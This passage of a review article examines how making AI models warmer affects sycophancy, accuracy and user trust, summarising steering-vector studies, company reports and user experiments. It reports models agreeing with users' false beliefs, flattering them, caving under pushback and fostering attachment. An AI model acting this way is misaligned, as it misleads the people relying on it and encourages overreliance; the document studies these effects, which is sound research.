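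Users can also make an assistant warmer by describing a character for it to play. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to 13 small open models. They asked each character whether it agreed with each of 4,950 opinions. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often, and the correlation was as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, the more agreeable characters agreed less often. Part of the link is close to true by definition, because the questionnaire that measured agreeableness also includes questions about avoiding conflict.

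Most characters agreed with the user less than the same model did with no character. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B's agreement score was 0.36 without a character and 0.05 on average with one. A program sorted the replies by keyword, so it may have missed some agreement that a character phrased in its own style. The comparison still matters for a warmth setting, because a warm character can be more sycophantic than a cold one but less sycophantic than the default.

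### Separating warmth from agreement inside a model

The Oxford team's warm replies included validating language, so the training may have taught models to endorse what users said as well as to sound friendly. The paper's results don't show how much each contributed. Other researchers have looked at a model's internal activity to see whether the two can be separated.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, used steering vectors, which have also been used in month-long trials with people. To make one, a researcher records a model's internal activity on examples that show a trait and on examples that don't, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activity as it writes should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait. They built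 one direction for warmth and one for sycophancy in Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, and scored both traits out of 100.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, using the original directions | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, after separating the directions | 51.5 | 42.0 to 43.0 |

Adding warmth did not change sycophancy, but this is limited evidence that the two are independent, because the model was already so sycophantic that it had little room to get worse, and its warmth rose by only 4.5 points. The reverse test provides stronger evidence. Reducing sycophancy also removed more than half of the model's warmth, because the two directions overlap. Ogasawara and colleagues then transformed the directions mathematically so that moving along one no longer meant moving along the other. This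 recovered a little under half of the lost warmth, while sycophancy stayed far below its starting level. They think some of the remaining loss is intrinsic.

The overlap may be partly because sycophancy takes several forms. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, distinguish agreement that comes from warmth and a wish for harmony, agreement that seeks approval through flattery, and agreement that avoids conflict. They prompted a Gemma-2 model to show each kind in 948 situations. A classifier given only the replies identified the kind correctly 57.8% of the time. The three kinds were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity, although they also shared one dominant direction there. If this holds more widely, making an assistant less warm would remove only one source of agreement, and users could hardly tell from the replies which source was left.

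In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its replies in steps to create seven levels, from strongly resisting the user's view to strongly endorsing it. Sycophancy rose steeply across the levels, while politeness and positive sentiment changed only modestly. A reply can therefore become much more sycophantic without becoming much more polite, though politeness is only part of warmth. The researchers then used the internal features that tracked the levels to control Llama 3.1 8B, which reduced its sycophancy more than the other methods they tried.

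### Proposed causes and a proposed remedy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth might make models less accurate. First, models learn from human writing, in which kindness often conflicts with candour, so people soften bad news and tell white lies to protect a relationship. A model that learns to write warmly may pick up these habits. Second, people rate a model's replies during training, and if they reward warmth even when the reply is wrong, the model may learn to put harmony ahead of accuracy.

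The team didn't test either explanation, but OpenAI's experience supports the second. In its account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025, OpenAI says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the problem. Before the release, the company's evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers were concerned about the change in tone and style.

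As a remedy, Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They leave open whether this would preserve both qualities.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was also twice as high when users pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%). Anthropic then used the ways people push back to create relationship scenarios for training. The model in training wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written principles. On a difficult test, the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on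 other subjects too. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so the new training may not explain all of the improvement. It also did not report whether Opus 4.7 stayed as warm, so the results don't show whether the training can reduce sycophancy without reducing warmth.

Earlier results suggest that it is hard to keep a model warm without making it sycophantic. Anthropic tested whether its 4.5 models could change course when they took over real conversations in which an older model might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. The company attributes the results to a trade-off between warmth or friendliness and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back, which testers sometimes found excessive, and then reduced this tendency in Opus. Opus 4.5 did very well on a different test, in which another model plays the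 user from the start, so the trade-off may appear mainly in conversations that have already gone wrong.

### Evidence from 2026 models

The five models in the *Nature* study date from 2024, and newer models may handle warmth better. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, offer the best available evidence on this, though they didn't set out to test a warmth setting. They tested eight current models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for a particular answer. Another model scored each conversation separately for sycophancy and for whether the assistant had properly acknowledged the user's feelings, so that kindness wouldn't be counted as giving in.

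With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models were sycophantic in between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the scenarios. The researchers chose each scenario from a pair of candidates, and when one of the tested models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed only one of the pair, they kept that one. The rates therefore probably overstate sycophancy in everyday use. Seven of the models rarely failed to acknowledge feelings. Grok, the least sycophantic model, was the exception and did so most often.

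The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. Gemini's sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures to acknowledge feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, and its failures to acknowledge feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. The researchers tried a third prompt on four models. It kept the rules about holding a position but replaced the neutral tone with moderate warmth and asked the model to recognise what the user had shared. Under this prompt, sycophancy was about half the ordinary rate or lower, and failures to acknowledge feelings almost disappeared.

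The last two prompts come closest to isolating the effect of warmth on sycophancy in 2026 models, because both contain the same rules about standing firm. The warmer one produced more sycophancy in all four models, by about 5 points in GPT-6-Astra and 17.5 in Gemini. The prompts differ in other ways, and Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the warmer one by hand to score well on their own test, so it might do worse on other tests. Still, the results suggest that the trade-off between warmth and resisting sycophancy persists in current models, and that a well-written prompt can make a model both warmer and less sycophantic than its default.

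In 94% of the sycophancy failures in these conversations, the assistant lapsed after its first reply. The *Nature* study could not have detected such later lapses because the Oxford team sent each model a single message. Its figures may therefore understate what happens when a user keeps arguing.

### What this means for the claim that only the style changes

Most of this evidence is compatible with OpenAI's assurance that a personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do. The warm models in the *Nature* study still had the knowledge and could usually show it on a standard test. But they used it less often in their replies, especially when the user was sad or mistaken, which makes an assistant less reliable for the user.

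No published test covers ChatGPT's own warmth setting. The closest evidence concerns a different change, in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier by adding touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy" compared with the previous personality, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. That may well be true, since the change was small and some warm prompts do no measurable harm. But OpenAI gave no figures in its announcement, and a test of one new default is weak evidence about a menu with three levels of warmth that users can combine with several base styles.

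OpenAI could easily run the missing experiment. It could ask ChatGPT the same questions at the More, Default and Less warmth settings, with and without a false belief or an expression of sadness, continue the conversation for several turns, and publish the error rates. Until it does, users have no good reason to assume that the three settings are equally reliable. They also have no good reason to treat Less as the accurate setting, because training Qwen-32B and GPT-4o to be colder left them about as accurate as before.

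## Short experiments comparing warm and neutral chatbots

Tests of warm models measure how often they give wrong answers, but a wrong answer misleads only people who accept it. Several recent experiments studied how people respond by giving them a chatbot for a few minutes or an hour and varying its manner. The results disagree, partly because the researchers defined warmth differently and partly because some tasks had no right answers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether extra trust was a mistake.

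### A quiz in which half the chatbot's answers were wrong

The experiment most relevant to calibration used a quiz. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, and everyone saw three right answers and three wrong ones. The researchers looked for questions that real chatbots get wrong. One asked which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button for a web search or consult any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

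Each participant got either a neutral or a warm chatbot at random. Both used GPT-4.1, and the neutral one kept the model's ordinary manner. The model rewrote the neutral answers to produce the warm ones, so the facts stayed the same. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so they found even the ordinary manner fairly warm. The experiment is therefore closer to comparing ChatGPT's More setting with Default than with Less.

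When the chatbots were wrong, people agreed with the warm one more often than the neutral one. In the team's statistical model, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a given person would accept a given wrong answer. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting it from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance with the warm one. If warmth made no difference, an effect at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time (p = .030). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth nudges people into overreliance.

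But warmth had almost the same effect on right answers. The table gives the effects in log-odds, where 0 means no effect and 0.7 means the odds double. The figures for trust and difficulty are for an increase of one standard deviation.

| Influence | Effect on agreeing with right answers | Effect on agreeing with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot instead of neutral | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| More trust in chatbots generally | 0.54 | 0.71 |
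| Participant thinks the question is hard for a chatbot | −1.55 | −1.87 |

The p-value for warmth's effect on right answers was .057, just above the usual cut-off of .05. The paper therefore treats the effect on wrong answers as real and the effect on right answers as unproven, and calls this "even more consequential" than a general effect would have been. But one p-value just below the cut-off and another just above it don't show that two effects differ. These two differ by 0.06, with a margin of error roughly fifteen times as large. Establishing that warmth affects wrong answers more would require testing the difference directly, which none of the paper's statistical models does.

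Even a general effect is uncertain. Across all six questions, warmth raised agreement by 0.47, with a p-value of .077. Warmth appears in nine of the paper's regression tables but is statistically significant in only one, so that one result could be due to chance.

### Agreeing more readily and judging less well

Psychologists analyse such judgements with signal detection theory, which separates *bias*, a general readiness to agree, from *sensitivity*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

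The quiz results seem to reflect a general readiness to agree with the chatbot. People accepted more answers, both right and wrong, if they trusted chatbots more, and fewer of both if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. Warmth raised acceptance about as much as one standard deviation of extra trust.

This would also explain why warmth didn't detectably change how many questions people got right (p = .225). The chatbot was right half the time, so agreeing with it more often led people to right answers as well as wrong ones. Each question also had four options, so people could switch from one wrong answer to the chatbot's wrong answer without lowering their score.

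Outside a quiz, readiness to agree may do more harm than these results suggest, because people who already accept most right answers can't accept many more. For example, a hypothetical user might accept 80% of a neutral chatbot's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Applying the two effects from the quiz raises those rates to about 89% and 58%, increases of 9 and 18 points, although the effects are nearly equal in log-odds. If the chatbot is right on 80 questions in 100, the user accepts about seven more right answers and four more wrong ones. That is less than two extra right answers for every extra wrong one, compared with four when both acceptance rates rise by the same number of points.

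Yazan and colleagues describe the influence of warmth as subconscious because only seven people mentioned it when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Four of the seven gave it as a reason to distrust the chatbot, and three as a reason to trust it. This is weak evidence about what the other 192 noticed, since people leave a lot out of short written answers.

### A warm assistant that argued against experts

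The same three researchers, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, got a different result in a larger experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about Harborview, a fictional city that planned to build an automatic flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

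The assistant ran on GPT-5.4 and used the same prepared arguments with everyone. It had four versions, which were warm, tailored, both or neither. When warm, it praised the participant's questions ("Great question") and added emojis. When tailored, it explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | People who had approved the budget and then rejected it |
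|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60% (41 of 68) |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% (39 of 72) |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 58% (42 of 73) |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% (44 of 78) |

The neutral assistant that didn't tailor its replies lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Without tailoring, warmth made the assistant 7.7 points less persuasive after adjusting for participants' characteristics (p = .022). With tailoring, warmth made it 4.0 points more persuasive, but that difference could easily be chance (p = .235). Averaged over both, warmth made almost no difference (−1.9 points, p = .431). The results therefore don't show that warmth generally makes an assistant less persuasive, especially for commercial chatbots, which now remember details about their users and tailor replies to them.

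Warmth made no visible difference to what people decided. Among those who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after talking to a warm assistant (86 of 151), and 57% did so after talking to a neutral one (80 of 140). With groups this size, the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to about 11 percentage points in either direction. Trust ratings hardly differed either. Because everyone talked to an assistant, the experiment can't show how many people would have changed their minds without one. But only 11 of the 116 people who had first rejected the budget moved towards the experts' view.

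Warmth increased agreement in the quiz but not here. Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis make an assistant seem less competent and that praise looks like an attempt to persuade. Either may be true, but the warm chatbot in the quiz also used praise and emojis, so they can't explain the difference by themselves. Neither experiment tested encouragement or patience without praise and emojis, which limits what we can learn from them about ChatGPT's warmth setting, where emoji use is a separate characteristic.

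Another possibility is that warmth matters more for facts than for opinions. Quiz participants who found two websites in conflict needed some way to choose, and a friendly answer might have swayed them. The budget had no correct answer, so participants had to weigh arguments. The researchers add that warmth seems to work mainly when people are uncertain, and that uncertainty may have mattered little when a bad decision about a fictional city had no consequences for the participant. But the quiz doesn't seem very different in this respect. A wrong answer there had almost no consequences either, and participants knew even less about Harborview than about forests and dolphins.

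The assistant's role may be the best explanation. The quiz chatbot looked like a helper, while an assistant that compliments a question and then attacks the official estimate seems to have an agenda, which may have made people more guarded. This doesn't explain why a warm assistant that also mentioned people's jobs and hobbies regained most of the lost persuasiveness, when it should have seemed even more like a salesperson. The researchers think personal references may suit a warm assistant and seem out of place coming from a neutral one, but nobody has tested this.

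Readability complicates all of these explanations. The warm answers were easier to read than the neutral ones, and when the team added readability to its model, the effect of warmth without tailoring was no longer distinguishable from zero. Because the warm wording changed readability, the study can't separate the effects of the two.

### An extroverted financial adviser

*The Decision to Verify* cites an earlier experiment as showing that people trust a warmer adviser more even when its guidance is worse. In that experiment, reported in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), people played investors with set preferences, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends. Each person told a chatbot what the investor wanted, discussed four shares with it and ranked them. In the personality part of the study, 31 people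 did this once with an "extroverted" adviser and once with a "conscientious" one, both running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

The experiment judged the advice by how closely each person's ranking matched a financial expert's, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The average was 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one. Rankings of only four shares vary a lot by chance, and with 31 people a gap of 0.14 is about the size of its standard error, so the experiment gives little reason to think the extroverted adviser's guidance was worse.

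People said they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 against 4.89 out of 7, p = .005). The evidence on trust is weaker. Emotional trust, or how content people felt about relying on the adviser, averaged 5.15 for the extroverted adviser and 5.04 for the other across all participants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was clear only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well (5.24 against 4.71, p = .034). Trust in the advisers' competence was about the same in either case.

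The two personalities also differed in more than warmth. The researchers told the extroverted adviser to be agreeable, open and calm but low in conscientiousness, and told the other to be conscientious and anxious but low in agreeableness. If the extroverted one did give worse advice, carelessness could be the reason, and ChatGPT's warmth setting doesn't include an instruction to be less careful.

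In the other half of the study, which is more worrying for calibration, 29 people compared an adviser that used the investor's preferences with one that did not have them. Rankings made with the informed adviser were closer to the expert's (0.31 against 0.11), but when it had the preferences wrong, they tended to go in the opposite direction from the expert's (−0.23). Yet people rated the informed and uninformed advisers almost equally for trust.

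### Compliments combined with agreement

Friendliness can also make people suspicious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people in the United States discussed self-driving cars with a GPT-4o chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral, and it either moved towards the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed by responding to statements such as "The LLM agent's messages seemed insincere". The table gives the average ratings out of 7, where higher means more authentic.

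| Manner | Chatbot kept presenting both sides | Chatbot moved towards the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

A chatbot that paid compliments seemed less authentic if it changed its position to agree with the user, whereas a neutral one seemed more authentic if it did. People who found the chatbot authentic tended to trust it more, and Sun and Wang infer that compliments and agreement together reduce trust. They also found that compliments made the chatbot feel more like a social presence (4.10 against 3.56), which was associated with more trust. Compliments could therefore raise or lower trust, depending on what else the chatbot did.

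If this is right, lowering the warmth of a sycophantic assistant could worsen trust calibration. The assistant would drop the flattery that might have made the user suspicious, and its remaining agreement would look like independent judgement. This is a concern for ChatGPT's "Less" warmth setting, because reducing warmth doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy.

However, the experiment is too weak to settle the matter. Participants rated how complimentary, warm and friendly the chatbot was, and the complimentary version scored 4.97 against 4.81 for the neutral one, so most people probably barely noticed the difference. The two factors, praise and agreement, also overlapped. Even when the complimentary chatbot was supposed to stay balanced, its instructions included the sample phrase "You're absolutely right!", which is agreement as much as praise. The experiment also measured people's trust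 in the chatbot without measuring whether that trust was justified, since opinions about self-driving cars aren't right or wrong in the way quiz answers are.

### Agreement without extra warmth

Agreement does much clearer damage when the user is factually mistaken. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates new to machine learning to fix two programs that trained a model badly. Each program contained four planted mistakes, such as failing to correct for unbalanced data. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's apparent misconceptions. The sycophantic chatbot was instructed to go along with the student's beliefs, while the other had no special instructions and usually corrected them.

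On average, students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The latter result was not statistically distinguishable from leaving the program alone. Individual results varied greatly, but each student used both chatbots, and the difference between the two was unlikely to be due to chance (p = .003). Students became more confident in correct beliefs after using the less sycophantic chatbot, but not after using the sycophantic one.

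The students relied on the two chatbots to a similar extent overall, but they spent significantly more of their time following bad advice from the sycophantic one. This can happen without users becoming more willing to accept advice. Suppose a user acts on 60% of all advice, good or bad. If 10 pieces of advice in 100 are wrong, the user acts on 6 of them, and if 40 are wrong, the user acts on 24. The rate of overreliance is 60% in both cases, but the harm is four times as great in the second. Warm models that make more errors would cause the same kind of harm, even if users trusted them no more than before.

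Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) didn't identify sycophancy as a difference between the chatbots, and 12 of those saw no difference at all. Some blamed themselves for asking poor questions. The students rated the chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. With only a few minutes on an unfamiliar task, they had no good way to tell that one chatbot had misled them.

*Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an earlier study of 100 people, reports the opposite reaction. When people used a model that agreed with false statements, their behaviour showed trust in it only 58% of the time, and their trust ratings fell during the task. Ratings rose in a comparison group. The two results are compatible if people withdraw trust only when they recognise the errors, which is hard for a beginner with a broken program.

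Bo and colleagues tried to make their chatbots differ only in agreement, so their experiment doesn't test warmth, but some students commented on tone in interviews. Several said an upbeat, agreeable chatbot made them suspect mistakes, and one would "rather have the chatbot be rude". Others said friendliness encouraged them to ask questions. One student had instructed ChatGPT to put honesty before validation and found it made no difference. People evidently interpret the same tone differently, so a single level of warmth is unlikely to produce the same trust in everyone.

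### False health claims and the option to check them

Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* tested a friendly manner and a possible remedy. The 477 participants were told that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, written in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. For example, the assistant claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

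People found the more conversational assistant more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. Seeming less mechanical is a poor reason to believe an assistant's claims about chemotherapy, because an assistant could detect emotions perfectly and still be wrong about cancer.

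Every answer was false, though, so any increase in trust counted as a mistake, and a chatbot too unpleasant for anyone to believe would have scored best. The experiment can't show whether a conversational manner would also have helped people accept true and useful health advice, as the quiz results suggest it would.

The remedy was a tool for checking whether evidence supported the assistant's answer. Some participants had no such tool, while others saw a small warning icon, had to click a checking button before continuing, or could choose whether to click one. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those with a choice did so. People who click an optional button may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the compulsory button is a better test of whether checking itself reduces trust.

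Of the quiz's 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere, so optional tools may mainly be used by the people who need them least. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one.

Checking didn't clearly help in the quiz either, since people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. This was a hard test because the researchers had deliberately picked questions on which sources conflict. One question was which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page supported the chatbot's wrong answer, Venezuela, so a participant who checked there would have become more confident in the error.

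People who more often consulted other AI tools scored higher, and *The Decision to Verify* recommends this as a strategy, but the details don't support the advice very well. The same person was no more accurate on questions where they used other AI tools more than usual. The higher scores may therefore reflect the kind of person who consults several tools, and a less careful user who copied the habit might gain nothing.

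A checking tool improves calibration only if it lowers trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. Liao and Sundar showed that checking can lower trust in wrong answers. The next step is to repeat the test with true answers mixed in, since a tool that made people doubt everything would replace overreliance with underreliance. A tool that passed this test would have an advantage over turning down the warmth, because it would give users evidence about the particular answer they were reading.

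The researchers chose the chatbot's manner in all seven experiments, and no session lasted longer than about 90 minutes. In the table, "trust" covers ratings and "reliance" covers what people did or decided.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Wrong answers included? | Effect on trust | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Decision to Verify* | Warm or ordinary wording | Yes, half | No rating of the particular chatbot | More agreement with wrong answers and, less certainly, with right ones |
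| *Personalized to Persuade* | Praise and emojis; tailoring | No correct answer existed | No detectable effect of warmth | No detectable effect of warmth |
| Takayanagi and colleagues | Extroverted or conscientious adviser | Not deliberately; an expert's ranking was the standard | More emotional trust in the extroverted adviser, but only in a subgroup | No clear difference in the quality of rankings |
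| Sun and Wang | Compliments; agreement with the user's opinion | No correct answer existed | Compliments raised trust through social presence, but lowered it through authenticity when combined with agreement | No measure of decisions |
| Bo and colleagues | Agreement with the user's mistakes | Yes, more from the sycophantic chatbot | Similar ratings of reliability | Similar reliance overall, but more overreliance |
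| *Flattering to Deceive* | Agreement with false statements | Yes | Lower | Lower |
| Liao and Sundar | Conversational style; checking tools | Yes, all | Higher with a conversational style, lower after checking | No measure of decisions |

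## Month-long trials of more and less relationship-seeking AI

People who set an assistant's warmth may keep that setting for months, but the short experiments lasted at most about 90 minutes. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made an AI more or less inclined to form a personal bond, then had people talk to it every weekday for four weeks. People found the friendlier versions more engaging, but that advantage shrank over the month while signs of attachment grew.

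The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied how relationship-seeking the AI was. This quality includes warmth, humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. ChatGPT's "More" warmth setting may produce only some of these, so the trial is a better guide to the direction of a warmth setting's effects than to their size.

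### A dial inside the model

The researchers controlled the AI, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, with a steering vector, the technique that Ogasawara and colleagues used on warmth and sycophancy. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The vector is a list of the same length, which the researchers add at one layer:

steered activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

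Here λ (lambda) is the strength. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is strongly relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies rather than computing it by subtracting averages. Each pair contained a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. The training adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the relationship-avoiding ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse.

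Steering gave the team finer control than a written instruction would have. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, one unit of λ moved the steered model by 2.39 points, while equivalent steps in a prompt moved GPT-4o by only 0.78. The steered model's behavior was also more stable. When simulated users said things like "act more like a tool" halfway through a conversation, its scores shifted by less than 0.25 points, while those of prompted models dropped by 3.9 to 4.5. ChatGPT's warmth setting probably works through a prompt, so its users are likely to get less consistent warmth than the people in this trial, and can change it by asking.

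With the vector set between −1 and +1, the model's scores on most of 12 standard tests stayed within 2% to 5% of their usual level. But sycophancy rose steadily with the setting, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. People with a friendlier AI therefore also had a more sycophantic one, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two traits.

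### Four weeks of weekday conversations

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. The 1,996 who started the conversations were each randomly assigned one of five relationship-seeking strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1) for the month. They talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes a day. Half discussed personal matters such as health and relationships, and half discussed UK policy, with the AI arguing for one side. Half had an AI that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions a month later.

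The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking AI (+0.5 or +1) with people who had a relationship-avoiding one (−0.5 or −1). All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Feeling connected to and understood by the AI | +10.3 |
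| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Even with these shifts, the average participant still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend. The month also made no measurable difference to participants' emotional or social health, which Kirk and colleagues scored using standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social connection. The difference in emotional health between the friendlier and colder AIs was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but very small average effects. The friendlier AI lifted people's mood slightly more during each conversation (2.5 points), but this also faded over the month.

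### Liking and wanting

In addiction research, liking is the pleasure people get from something and wanting is the drive to seek it out. The two normally go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern by tracking how engaging and likeable people found the AI each day, and how sad they were each week that the conversations had finished.

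In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding AI. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking AI fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the relationship-avoiding AI rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the relationship-avoiding AI more engaging over time.

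Someone who tries two warmth levels on the first evening may therefore notice a difference almost three times as large as the one they would notice after a month. The friendlier AI was still slightly ahead on average at the end, so first impressions exaggerated the preference but didn't get its direction wrong. They would mainly mislead people who had only a slight preference to begin with, or who accepted some drawback, such as more agreement, to get a more enjoyable assistant. Each participant used only one version, so we can't tell from the trial how many would have switched if they could.

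Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose in every group, and rose faster with the relationship-seeking AI. But the rise came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI. People may also be sad when an enjoyable evening class ends, without being dependent on it. More tellingly, people felt less understood by the AI as the month went on, and this decline was faster with the relationship-seeking AI.

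The team also used a measure that didn't rely on self-reported feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, but 44% did it, and the odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately relationship-seeking AI, but they were also elevated with the coldest version, so on average the friendlier and colder AIs didn't differ. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest AI, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version. Making an assistant very cold evidently doesn't stop people from treating it socially, and may disappoint them when they do.

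Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the team regard as a sign of dependency forming. This pattern was roughly 4 percentage points more common with a relationship-seeking AI than with a relationship-avoiding one. When people also discussed personal matters, the difference was about 9 points. The sorting is crude because it treats a slight decline in liking the same as a steep one. The general rise in sadness in the last week also put more people into the "wanting" groups.

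A smaller trial gives another reason to be careful about describing AI use as addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a three-week experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the experiment ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### The default is also a dose

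Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting companionship in future all peaked at a relationship-seeking level of about +0.5 and were lower at +1. The model remained coherent at +1, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that people recoil when an AI shows too much emotion or claims experiences it can't have had. They compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

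The team gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to see where ordinary assistants fall on this scale, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies. Relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a strength of +0.28, which is closer to the peak than to zero. The estimate comes from one reply per prompt and a single automated judge, and it includes no models from 2026. But if it is roughly right, people who never change a warmth setting are already using a moderately relationship-seeking assistant.

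Liking and attachment peaked at about the same level of relationship-seeking. A company that tuned its default to get the highest user ratings would therefore also produce the most attachment, without intending to. Typical training methods push in that direction because they reward replies that people prefer in single interactions, when relationship-seeking is most appealing.

The setting's effect also depends on where the default sits. If ChatGPT's Default is near +0.28, Less would probably reduce attachment, while More might increase it or go past the peak and put people off. OpenAI hasn't published where its three levels fall on any such scale, so users can't know which effect to expect.

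### What four weeks did to trust

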